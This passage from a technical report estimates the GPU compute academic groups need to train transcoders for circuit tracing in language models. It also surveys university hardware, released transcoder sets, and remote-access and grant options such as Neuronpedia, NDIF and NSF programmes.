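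A further training run also brought little benefit. Zhao and colleagues were studying a chat model, so they continued training their PLTs on a million chat conversations. They then used graphs from the PLTs from before and after this training to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones. The score (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) rose from 70.2 to 72.0 on school mathematics problems and fell from 92.5 to 91.4 on arithmetic. An academic group with a similar purpose could reasonably skip this step.

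It is sometimes unclear whether a run was academic or industrial. Hanna and colleagues trained PLTs for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* then used those PLTs. Michael Hanna is at the University of Amsterdam, but he did the work for that paper through a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. All the PLTs have 163,840 features per layer, 160 times the width of the smallest model and 32 times that of the largest. By the dense formula, training the whole set would take about 580 H100-hours per billion training tokens at 50% utilisation, with the PLTs for the 14-billion-parameter model accounting for nearly 40% of that.

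### Partial runs and narrow dictionaries

Researchers seldom publish attempts they abandoned, so the runs above can't show how often a lack of compute stops a project. The closest available evidence comes from papers whose authors trained less than they wanted to. In several of these papers, the full training run looks small enough for one GPU or one server.

Monroe and colleagues say they trained a CLT on only two of their chess model's eight layers "because of compute constraints" and because those layers seemed to have the most interpretable representations. A two-layer CLT has five weight matrices, while an eight-layer CLT has 44. A full CLT for the largest model in the family would have about 370 million parameters and need about 4.4 gigabytes of GPU memory before activations. The team trained that largest model on eight A100s for about a week, so it had access to far more memory than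 the full CLT would need.

The team was probably limited by time on shared GPUs, or by how much of it was worth using on a preliminary analysis. Interpretability was one of three topics in the paper, and the team used the CLT to find features for tactics such as forks and pins. Unlike tracing how the model chooses a move, that doesn't require all eight layers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) studies prompts that get around a model's safety training. Because of memory limits, its main experiments used PLTs for only the first six layers of Llama 2 7B. The researchers later covered all 32 layers, with 4,096 features per layer. One such PLT needs only about 0.4 gigabytes for its weights and optimiser state, so the memory problem must have come mainly from something else, such as the language model or an attempt to train several layers together.

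The PLTs with full coverage have very narrow dictionaries. Each has 4,096 features, as many as there are entries in Llama 2 7B's vectors. This expansion factor of 1 leaves little room to separate concepts that share neurons. Zhao and colleagues used 32 times as many features on a model with the same width and number of layers.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining interpretability results to non-specialists, trained an even smaller CLT. It has 512 features per layer, fewer than the 768 entries in GPT-2's vectors, and was trained for 1,500 steps with a batch size of 16. That may be enough to demonstrate an interface, but it is a poor guide to what a research-quality CLT requires. Counting papers that trained a transcoder would therefore overstate how many groups can train a useful one.

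Better software removed the GPU memory limit in at least one case. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on about 200 million tokens. Most of their CLTs had an expansion factor of 32, but they used about 4 for a Llama model because GPU memory was limited. Several of the same researchers then built CLT-Forge, whose feature sharding let them train the CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with a factor of 32. They still needed eight H100s, so the software mainly helps groups that already have a server of that size.

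### Sweeps, failed runs and analysis

A single run's GPU-hours leave out the runs that researchers used to choose settings, the ones that failed, and the work of interpreting the result. Three projects report enough to estimate these costs:

| Project | Main training | Whole project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | 140 H200-hours | about 900 to 1,000 H200-hours | 6 to 7 |
| Concepts in image models | 80 A40-hours | 320 A40-hours | 4 |
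| Looped transformers | 3,700 H200-hours | 10,700 H200-hours | 2.9 |

In the first project, most of the extra time went to comparing training methods. Shabalin and Piotrowski spent about 300 H200-hours on a single layer of Gemma 3 4B. A typical run took three hours, so that would be enough for about 100 runs. Sweeps with JumpReLU took another 225 to 350 hours, more than it took to train all five complete sets of transcoders. Evaluation added roughly 230 hours. A group that only wants to trace circuits would need fewer comparisons and could copy settings from their paper.

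The second row comes from *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies how two image models represent abstract concepts. Training the transcoders took a quarter of the GPU time, and extracting circuits, testing them with interventions and other analyses took the rest. For models this small, with about 86 million parameters each, faster transcoder training would reduce the total only slightly.

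*DeepLoop* (2026) studies language models that apply the same layers repeatedly, not transcoders, but it is unusual in reporting the compute used for unpublished work. The published experiments took about 3,700 GPU-hours, and the variants and tests left out of the paper took about 7,000. The 800 B200-hours in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* include debugging and would cost about $7,600 at the rental price given earlier.

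Failed runs usually take less compute to fix with PLTs, because the affected layers can be retrained separately, while a bad setting in a CLT can require retraining every layer. In the study of jailbreaks, the first sparsity setting made several early PLT layers collapse. In the first layer, 99.3% of features were dead and an average of 2.7 were active. The researchers retrained only the affected layers, with no sparsity penalty. This restored the active features but removed the main pressure towards sparsity.

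Harrasse and colleagues stopped training a CLT once its L0 fell below 10 and it explained more than 70% of the variance, rather than fixing the length of the run in advance. This rule can prevent a wasted run if training reaches both targets, but a group using it can't know beforehand how many GPU-hours to request. Their study also needed a separate CLT for each language model, so comparing models multiplied the compute needed for training.

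Repeating a run with different random seeds also multiplies the compute needed. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare two or three stages of a language model's training, with three seeds for each comparison. One run took about 6 hours on an A100 for two stages and 12 for three, so all three seeds took about 18 or 36 A100-hours. Even McDougall and colleagues repeated only one combination of width and sparsity in each group of dictionaries that had extra seeds. Skipping repeats is risky for circuit tracing because many transcoder features vary between runs.

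Interpreting features can eventually take more compute than training the transcoders. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes on one H100 to compute an attribution graph for a simple question about an image. Collecting the text and images that activate the graph's roughly 1,000 features took another 20 H100-hours. At that rate, 24 graphs take as much compute as training the PLTs. They analysed features graph by graph because analysing every feature in advance would have taken more compute. Someone still had to group the features by hand.

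Using a language model to describe features adds API costs. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude in one of their evaluations. The CLT on Llama 3.2 1B has just over a million features, so even one call per feature would take more than ten times as many calls. A group can avoid most of this cost by describing only the features that appear in its graphs.

The next table shows how slower training and exploratory work could change the earlier estimates. It assumes that training is 6.7 times slower than the formula predicts, as it was for the CLT on Llama 3.2 1B, and that exploratory work raises the total by the same factor as in *DeepLoop*.

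| Target | H100-hours by the formula | At the observed speed | With exploratory runs | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PLT | 31 | 210 | 600 | 2,100 |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLT | 220 | 1,500 | 4,300 | 15,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PLT | 360 | 2,400 | 7,000 | 25,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, CLT | 4,000 | 27,000 | 78,000 | 270,000 |

Each factor comes from a single project, so the results could easily be two or three times too high or too low. They are probably too high for PLTs, because a group can tune its settings on one layer before training the rest. A group can't do this with a CLT, although it can test settings on a narrower dictionary or a smaller model. Even one successful run of the CLT on Gemma 2 9B would cost about $95,000 at the observed speed.

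## Surveys of academic compute and counts of the models that papers study

Few academic groups could rent that much compute. In the most detailed survey of academic hardware, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. They depend on their institutions' GPUs, so rental prices matter less to them than how many connected GPUs they can get and for how long.

### The GPUs academics can use

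Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed academic researchers about their access to compute for *$100K or 100 Days*, over three weeks in April 2024. The survey had 50 respondents from 35 institutions in several countries, and about 60% were PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time on one project. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common cards were the RTX 3090 (24 GB of memory), the A6000 (48 GB) and the A100 (up to 80 GB). Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s.

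Only 24% of respondents reported having InfiniBand, a fast network between servers that is common in large training clusters, and 41% said their cluster could not run a job across several servers. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their compute at 3 or lower out of 5. One respondent said waits for GPUs could reach two or three days, and another said they were much longer around deadlines.

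The team recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so the exact percentages should carry little weight. The averages also hide large differences. A professor at an American liberal arts college had one desktop with four RTX 3090s, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

Khandelwal and colleagues also timed training on this kind of hardware and found that it could do more than academics usually assume. EleutherAI originally trained Pythia-1B, a small research language model, on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s would need 41 days with default settings. After they searched through standard optimisations, such as compiled code and splitting the optimiser's data across cards, their estimate fell to 18 days, which is less than half the GPU time of the original run.

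With default settings, training took about six times as long as the cards' peak speeds implied. By the same measure, Draye and colleagues' CLT on Llama 3.2 1B took about 13 times as long. Transcoder training may therefore have similar room for improvement, but the benchmark's optimisations wouldn't fix slow data loading, which probably caused that CLT's delay. The benchmark used random data and assumed that loading real data would cause no delay.

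Larger studies also find that four GPUs is typical. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs and a mean of 46, because a few projects used far more than the rest. Academic and industrial papers used similar numbers of GPUs, but industry dominated the top of the range in total computing speed.

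Published GPU counts are an unreliable guide to what a project used. Hao and colleagues compared the counts in 140 papers with the counts that authors gave them. Authors reported more GPUs than the paper did in 46% of cases, fewer in 15% and the same number in 39%. Some had left experiments out of the paper, and others had used several clusters but described only one. Most papers gave no GPU count. The team's software found a count in about 17% of papers, but it missed about a third of the counts that human readers could find.

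The most recent hardware figures come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP). Among 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two GPUs, about half used three to eight, and 12% used nine or more. The median paper's hardware had the peak speed of four A100s. These figures include industrial papers. Papers with an industry author reported about 85% more computing capacity than others from the same year, venue and topic, so the typical academic machine is probably somewhat smaller.

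Other evidence from 2026 is patchy. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), which appeared in November, still cites a 2024 survey for academics' GPU access. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) lists 87 academic clusters. Twelve require a peer-reviewed proposal, ten serve only particular research groups and nine require a simple request. But it sorts the clusters by processor cores, which is a poor guide to how many GPUs a group could get. Interviewees in *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) described universities that couldn't afford enough GPUs and students who relied on laptops.

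### Which transcoders fit on these machines

The table below shows how long the training runs estimated earlier would take on two machines. One has four A100s, roughly what a typical respondent had, and the other is a well-equipped server with eight H100s. The shorter time in each range assumes 50% utilisation. The longer time assumes training is 6.7 times slower, as it was for the CLT on Llama 3.2 1B.

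| Model | PLTs, four A100s | PLTs, eight H100s | CLT, eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 to 38 hours | 1 to 6 hours | 4 to 27 hours |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 to 7 days | 4 to 26 hours | 1 to 8 days, with a smaller optimiser |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12 to 80 days | 2 to 13 days | does not fit |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 to 7 months | 5 to 34 days | does not fit |

PLTs for all four models fit on a single server, or on a single 80-gigabyte card if the group trains one layer at a time. The liberal arts college's desktop could train PLTs on Gemma 2 2B in about five days at 50% utilisation, or a month at the slower speed. For the 9B and 14B models, the main constraint is time. Training might occupy four A100s for months, and exploratory runs could triple the total.

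Training by layer also suits the way universities share GPUs. One layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 27 hours on an A100 at 50% utilisation. A group can submit the 42 layers as separate jobs and run each whenever a GPU is free, whereas a CLT job can't start until enough connected GPUs are free at once.

A CLT on Llama 3.2 1B needs about 230 gigabytes for its weights and optimiser data, so it fits on four 80-gigabyte A100s. The CLT on Gemma 2 2B needs two connected servers with ordinary Adam, or one with the lighter optimisers described earlier.

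Another option is offloading, which keeps the optimiser's data in the server's main memory. Khandelwal and colleagues included it in their benchmark. For this CLT, offloading would leave about 0.27 terabytes on the GPUs and put 0.54 terabytes in main memory, which is within the one terabyte that their A100 servers had. Offloading slows each step, but it is unclear how much it would slow a CLT.

Nearly everyone in the survey had too few GPUs to train CLTs on the larger models. Better-equipped respondents had 8 to 16, but a CLT for Gemma 2 9B needs about 60, or eight full servers, and one for Qwen3-14B needs about 120. Even with the most compact optimiser discussed earlier, which has not been shown to work for CLTs, Gemma 2 9B would need at least four servers and Qwen3-14B at least seven.

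Training on less data doesn't remove this barrier. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports training CLTs on models up to Llama 70B with an expansion factor of 8 and only 100 million tokens. By the earlier formulas, the largest CLT would take about 600 H100-hours, less than PLTs on Qwen3-14B. But with ordinary Adam, it would need around 270 cards with 80 gigabytes each at once. The CLT on the 7-billion-parameter Llama would take only about 25 H100-hours of arithmetic but would still need 12 cards.

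### The models that papers study

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined which models interpretability papers study. It started with 411 works cited in a survey of the field and kept the 184 published since 2019 that ran experiments on open transformer models. For each paper, it recorded the largest model studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%.

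They also found that in 2019 and 2020 the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in interpretability papers, and that by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. This ratio can grow even if interpretability researchers move to larger models, as long as developers scale up faster.

Both figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 mechanistic interpretability papers at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, so the review predates much of the field. The 40% threshold is also outdated, because Gemma 2 2B scores about 51% and a paper that studied nothing larger would now count as work on a more capable model.

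Later sources suggest that small models are still common, but none counts circuit-tracing papers by model size and affiliation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, says that researchers mainly use models with 1 or 2 billion parameters to test sparse autoencoder methods before scaling up. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that much of the field uses simplified tasks and small models, and that the results may not transfer to realistic settings. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, used six models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters for its tests across model families.

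The most detailed recent count, in *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), covers only interpretability research on syntax up to July 2025. Google's BERT, from 2018, accounted for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. The review attributes this to BERT's early release, strong baseline performance and suitability for many research questions. Lack of hardware is a poor explanation for BERT's dominance, because its largest original version has about 340 million parameters and the cards in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey can run much larger models.

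### Compute and citations

Chen and colleagues tested whether the NLP papers in their 2020–2025 sample were more influential if they used more GPUs. A strong link would put groups limited to small machines at a serious disadvantage. The researchers used a language model to extract the GPUs each paper reported, after checking its accuracy against 400 hand-labelled papers. For each paper's largest configuration, they multiplied the number of GPUs by the card's peak speed.

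Only 38.5% of the papers gave both a GPU model and a count, although the share rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. The citation analysis used 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, so that each had time to gather citations. It controlled for year, venue, topic, team size and number of organisations.

A tenfold increase in GPU capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8) in a paper's citation rank among papers from the same year and topic. With a broader comparison group from the OpenAlex database, the estimate was 1.3 points and could be zero. The expected number of raw citations was 61% higher for a tenfold increase in capacity, but a few very highly cited papers can raise that figure without changing most papers' ranks.

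*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports that the top fifth of papers by GPU capacity had over 80% of the total capacity but only 27 to 32% of the citations, and most of them were not highly cited. The title is accurate, but it does not mean that compute makes no difference, since the regressions still show a positive association between compute and impact.

Chen and colleagues also emphasise that adding GPU capacity to their main model explained only 0.4% more of the variation in citation rank. Citations depend on many things, so a factor can explain little of the variation and still matter on average. But the association doesn't show that extra GPUs cause extra citations. When the team added controls such as the authors' earlier citations, the estimate fell from 3.1 points to 2.7, and other differences between groups could account for more of the association.

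The study has two further limits for interpretability. It records the hardware a paper lists, but not how long the researchers used it or how large a model they studied. It also can't include projects that groups never started because they lacked GPUs, and a shortage might do the most harm by preventing such projects.

### Why these figures can't show what causes the choice of small models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that many papers kept using weaker models after better open ones appeared, and suggest that engineering and infrastructure barriers may be part of the reason. This is plausible, and it is also their argument for NDIF, the shared facility they built. But the same pattern would appear if researchers preferred small models because experiments run faster, earlier work provides a comparison, or the circuits are easier to check. The counts also combine academic and industrial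 papers. If industrial researchers with plenty of GPUs choose similar models, a hardware shortage can't be the whole explanation.

Surveys record what compute researchers have and want, but not which models they would study if they had more. Most of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents said they would run experiments that needed more compute if they had the hardware. But only 57% used GPUs to analyse models, and those experiments could just as well involve training a larger model from scratch.

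People's research plans also affect how much compute they feel they lack. In a survey by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, researchers who used more compute worried more about not having enough. Someone who chose a topic because they had only four GPUs may report no shortage. Low concern is therefore weak evidence that hardware doesn't matter, and high concern may come mostly from people who already use a lot of compute.

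Reports of experiments that failed for lack of memory are more direct evidence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that one circuit-finding method, E-ACT, needed too much memory to run on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, even on an 80-gigabyte A100. The same researchers studied models of that size with other methods, using one A100 per run, so the limit depended on the method as well as the hardware.

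*Discursive Circuits* (2025) shows that memory can limit research even on small models. The researchers studied GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters, on a server with four 48-gigabyte cards. They also tried GPT-2 large on 80-gigabyte A100s, and wrote that moving to models such as Llama would require more memory-efficient methods. The weights of GPT-2 medium take up less than a gigabyte at 16 bits, so the analysis used most of the memory. A count of papers by model size would include this one as a study of a small model, but would not show that memory was the reason for the model's size.

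A stronger test would follow the same groups as their access to compute changed. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a compute grant with those who narrowly missed one, and check whether the winners moved to larger models. If they did, limited hardware had probably kept them on small models. If they instead trained more transcoders on the same small models, hardware probably wasn't the main reason they had chosen those models.

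## What released transcoders, remote access and compute grants change

Many groups don't have to train a transcoder, because someone has already released one for a model they could study. Hosted tools can also let them analyse it without their own GPU. For groups that do have to train one, grants provide time on larger machines, and fellowships provide hardware and people who know how to use it. How much each of these helps depends mostly on which model the group wants to study.

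### Models with released transcoders

The table lists the main public transcoder sets. Google trained the PLTs for Gemma 2 and all the listed sets for Gemma 3. Zhao and colleagues trained the PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B, and Hansen released the CLTs for Qwen3. Most of the rest came from Hanna and colleagues, who wrote the circuit-tracer library.

| Model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | two, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
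| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | one, with 524,000 features |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | yes | none listed |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | for some sizes |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes, for base and chat models | 270M and 1B only |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none listed | one |

PLTs are available for models with up to 27 billion parameters. The CLTs in circuit-tracer's own list are for models with up to 2 billion, except for one for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

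Downloading released transcoders saves the most for the largest models. One of Google's sets of PLTs for Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 features in each of 62 layers, or 175 billion parameters in total. If Google trained it on 8 billion tokens, as it did most of its wider dictionaries, the dense formula gives about 4,700 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or roughly $16,500 at the rental price used earlier. At the speed of the academic CLT run on Llama 3.2 1B, the same training would take 31,000 H100-hours and cost $110,000. A group that downloads the set needs only about 350 gigabytes of disk space.

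Transcoders come out later than the models they are for, however. Google published Gemma 3 in March 2025 and its transcoders nine months later. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language models' features, had SAEs for the newer Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 models but no transcoders. SAEs don't imitate an MLP's computation, so a group that wants transcoder graphs for one of these models would probably have to train the transcoders itself.

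To read a graph, users need to see the passages that activate each feature as well as have the weights. When circuit-tracer first supported Gemma 3, it could display graphs only for the 270-million-parameter models and some of the 1-billion ones, because nobody had yet supplied those passages for the others. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia had pages for more than 64 million SAE and transcoder features across ten Gemma 3 models, although it was still uploading some of the data.

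It is hard to tell how many people use these releases for circuit tracing. Neuronpedia gives figures for what it holds, such as more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data, but those don't show how many graphs its visitors compute or how many of those graphs are used in research.

### Tracing a 14-billion-parameter model on one GPU

A group that downloads a transcoder still needs hardware to run it. Hanna and colleagues' PLTs for Qwen3-14B have 67 billion parameters, which take up 134 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The language model takes up about 30 gigabytes more. Together they need more memory than two 80-gigabyte cards have, even before the analysis begins.

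Hanna and colleagues avoid this by keeping the decoders on disk:

1. The library runs the language model on the prompt and records the input to each MLP.
2. The encoders determine which features are active.
3. The library reads the decoder vectors it needs from disk and copies them to the GPU.
4. It computes the arrows of the attribution graph from those vectors.

This works because a prompt activates so few features. If 2,000 features are active, their decoder vectors take up about 20 megabytes, compared with 67 gigabytes for all the decoders. The transcoders' file format must also let a program read part of a file without loading the rest. Hanna and colleagues report tracing circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools had stopped at 2 billion.

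For Qwen3-14B, moving the decoders to disk is not enough, because the encoders take up another 67 gigabytes. The 2026 version of the library can also load encoders from disk, so the GPU never has to hold them all at once. Each layer's encoder takes up only 1.7 gigabytes. To use this option, a group may first have to convert the transcoders to the library's own format.

Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. The 24-gigabyte RTX 3090 is enough for Gemma 2 2B, and the 48-gigabyte A6000 is enough for the larger models. Khandelwal and colleagues found both cards to be among the most common in universities, so most groups that could not train a CLT on Gemma 2 2B can still analyse one.

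CLTs need more disk space than PLTs. The 2.5-million-feature CLT for Gemma 2 2B has about 84 billion parameters and takes up 167 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than 30 times the size of the language model. It fits easily on an ordinary solid-state drive, but reading from the drive makes each graph take longer to compute.

Gemma 3 27B has released PLTs, but running it takes more memory than most of these cards have. The language model alone takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits. The library also has to run Gemma 3 through a second, experimental engine that is slower and uses memory less efficiently. Users probably need at least an 80-gigabyte card, and even that may limit them to short prompts.

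### Tracing without a GPU

Google Colab provides free access to a T4 GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. Hanna and colleagues' tutorial runs on it, but only with Gemma 2 2B. Their notebook for Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, needs a local GPU.

Neuronpedia requires no code. A user types a prompt, and the site computes the graph on its own GPUs and displays it with feature descriptions written by a language model. In November 2025 it supported Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and it added Gemma 3 in January 2026. In April, Lin and colleagues added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that also explain attention, using dictionaries from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Most other transcoder graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

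These tools are good enough to reproduce some published results. Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and used the 2.5-million-feature CLT to trace its answer, Austin. The graph contained features for Texas. When they reversed these features and strongly activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's most likely answer changed to Sacramento. A student could repeat this experiment without training anything.

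Neuronpedia limits how many requests each user can make, which is a problem for a study that needs thousands of graphs. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing*, a post about the software that now runs the site, that faster code has made it possible to raise those limits and accept longer prompts. On the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new software processes over 40 times as much text per second as the widely used Transformers library. That figure is for running a language model, so attribution graphs may speed up much less. Lin also released the software, so a group with its own GPUs can run it without these limits.

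Both services depend on others continuing to pay for the GPUs. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Manifund among its supporters. A group planning a multiyear project would be wise to keep copies of the transcoders and feature descriptions it uses.

### Fine-tuned models and other people's dictionaries

Academics often study models they have fine-tuned themselves, for which no one has released transcoders. Applying the base model's transcoders to the fine-tuned model takes the least compute. A notebook included with circuit-tracer does this with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

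How well a base model's transcoders work on a fine-tuned version depends on what fine-tuning changed. If the new behaviour recombines concepts the base model already had, the old features may still describe it. If fine-tuning created a new concept, the transcoders have no feature for it, and its influence ends up in the error terms. That concept may be what the group wants to find. To check for this, the group could compute graphs for the same prompts in both models and compare the replacement scores. A clear drop in the fine-tuned model would suggest that the old transcoders are missing something.

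In that case, the group can continue training the released transcoders on the new model. For a set of PLTs with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, another 100 million tokens would take about 3 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or 21 (about $75) at the slower speed observed in practice. In Zhao and colleagues' study, further training on chat conversations barely changed how well the graphs identified reasoning errors, so a short run seems a sensible first attempt.

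Released transcoders help much less with research on how circuits develop during training, because each saved checkpoint of a language model is a slightly different model. Transcoders trained on the finished model may fit late checkpoints reasonably well, but early ones would need their own. A study of 20 checkpoints could therefore need many transcoder training runs.

A group that reuses a dictionary also accepts other people's choices of width, sparsity and training text. Hanna and colleagues' dictionaries for Qwen3, for example, have the same width for every model size, so someone comparing circuits across the five sizes could mistake an effect of the fixed width for a difference between the models. Checking this would require retraining the dictionaries for at least some layers at a different width.

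### How remote access works

Remote access helps when a model is too large for a group's own GPUs. Circuit tracing requires reading and changing activations, but commercial services for such models usually return only text or token probabilities. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research facility led by Northeastern University, lets researchers do both through a Python library called NNsight.

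As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, a researcher writes ordinary code that picks out activations to record or change. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations and sends the graph to NDIF instead of running it locally. The server already has the language model in GPU memory. It runs the model, applies the researcher's operations at the right points, and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

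NDIF lets many researchers share one copy of a model without downloading or loading it themselves. On an ordinary cluster, each user needs a separate copy, and loading time grows almost in proportion to model size. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a task may last only a fraction of a second.

Each model has its own queue. According to the NNsight guide, users can bundle several runs into one session, which waits in the queue only once. Later runs can use activations from earlier ones without sending them back to the researcher. That suits intervention tests, where a researcher might record a feature's normal activation, change it and compare the results.

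In *Cracking open AI's black box*, NDIF describes its 2026 hardware as one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each. It listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", which presumably means users have to wait for those two to load. The H200 server can't hold all four models at once, because it has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory and Llama 3.1 405B alone takes up 0.8 terabytes at 16 bits.

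Users can also request models that are not on that list. NDIF (2025) tested this in a pilot that autumn, partly for people studying checkpoints, and its website now offers deployment on demand.

Access is free, but users of the publicly funded hardware need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Groups with neither can run NNsight on their own machines. The facility began with a $9 million award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), described in *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* from NCSA, the University of Illinois supercomputing centre that houses the machines.

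NDIF counts more than 110 published papers and over 1,200 members in its online community. The papers used NNsight, NDIF or both, so some probably ran entirely on the researchers' own GPUs. The paper count shows that the software is popular, but it overstates how much research depended on the shared hardware.

### Can NDIF trace circuits or supply training data?

In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues planned to connect circuit-tracer to NDIF "soon". The library can now use NNsight as its engine, which should make the connection easier. But its documentation for version 0.5.0, from 2026, describes running it on Neuronpedia or from the user's Python code and command line, and doesn't mention NDIF.

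A determined group could write its own version, since NNsight lets users compute gradients and attach extra networks to a model. The group could download the MLP inputs for one prompt, find the active features on its own computer and send back only their vectors, which take up about 33 megabytes for 2,000 features. Sending a whole transcoder with each request would be impractical, because Zhao and colleagues' PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B take up nearly 70 gigabytes.

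But Llama 3.1 8B also runs on a single academic GPU, so tracing it remotely would save little. Remote tracing would be most useful for Llama 3.1 70B and the two larger models, but none of the transcoder sets listed above covers them.

A group can avoid the problem by tracing circuits through neurons, as Arora and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B. NDIF gives access to the neurons of a 70-billion-parameter model, but the group would have to work out for itself what each neuron responds to.

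The amount of data to transfer limits the use of NDIF for training new transcoders. The table shows how long it would take to move MLP inputs and outputs from NDIF to a university over a dedicated 10-gigabit connection, at 2 bytes per value.

| Data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One 20-token prompt, all layers | 10 MB, under a second | 52 MB, under a second |
| 1 billion tokens, one layer | 16 TB, 4 hours | 33 TB, 7 hours |
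| 1 billion tokens, all layers | 520 TB, 5 days | 2,600 TB, 24 days |

These times are optimistic, because universities share their connections among many users. On a 1-gigabit connection, each transfer would take ten times as long. Activations for the 12 billion tokens assumed earlier for the 70B model would take nearly ten months to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

Transferring one layer's activations at a time looks possible, but the remote GPUs would then be the bottleneck. Running Llama 3.1 70B on 12 billion tokens would occupy all eight H200s for about five days at 50% utilisation. The group would have to repeat most of that work for every layer unless it could store the other layers' activations.

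Training inside NDIF would avoid the transfer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NNsight to support training loops, and users could train something small, such as a classifier that reads one layer's activations. A PLT for one layer of the 70B model would occupy about 54 gigabytes of GPU memory for days. The hardware could handle this, but NDIF is built around short shared tasks and is poorly suited to such long runs. In practice, NDIF is useful for running and modifying large models, but a group that wants to train transcoders needs its own GPUs for long periods.

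### What a grant of computer time buys

In the United States, academics can get those GPUs for free through NSF's ACCESS programme, which gives researchers time on a national network of computers. Faculty, researchers and graduate students can apply even if they have no other grant, according to University of Houston's *NSF ACCESS*. A second programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), supports AI research specifically. NDIF uses NAIRR resources, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, so one award can indirectly support many groups.

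Awards vary in size, and GPU charging rules differ between machines, so the table measures four possible awards in H100-hours and shows how many complete projects each would cover. It uses the earlier estimates that allow for slow code and exploratory runs.

| Award in H100-hours | PLTs, Gemma 2 2B | CLT, Gemma 2 2B | PLTs, Gemma 2 9B | CLT, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
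| 10,000 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 83 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 166 | 23 | 14 | 1 |

A group that copied someone else's settings could do much more with 50,000 hours. It could train the CLT on Gemma 2 9B, which takes an estimated 27,000 hours, but if that run failed, too few hours would remain for another.

At $3.53 per H100-hour, $10,000 in company cloud credits buys about 2,800 hours. That is enough for one successful run of the CLT on Gemma 2 2B at the observed speed, but not for a full project. The credits are useful only if the provider will rent the group enough connected H100s at once.

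Britain's AI Research Resource, the European Union's EuroHPC programme and Canada's Digital Research Alliance also offer academics public computing time, and have machines large enough for bigger CLTs. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each with an H100-class GPU. A group's location largely determines which schemes it can use.

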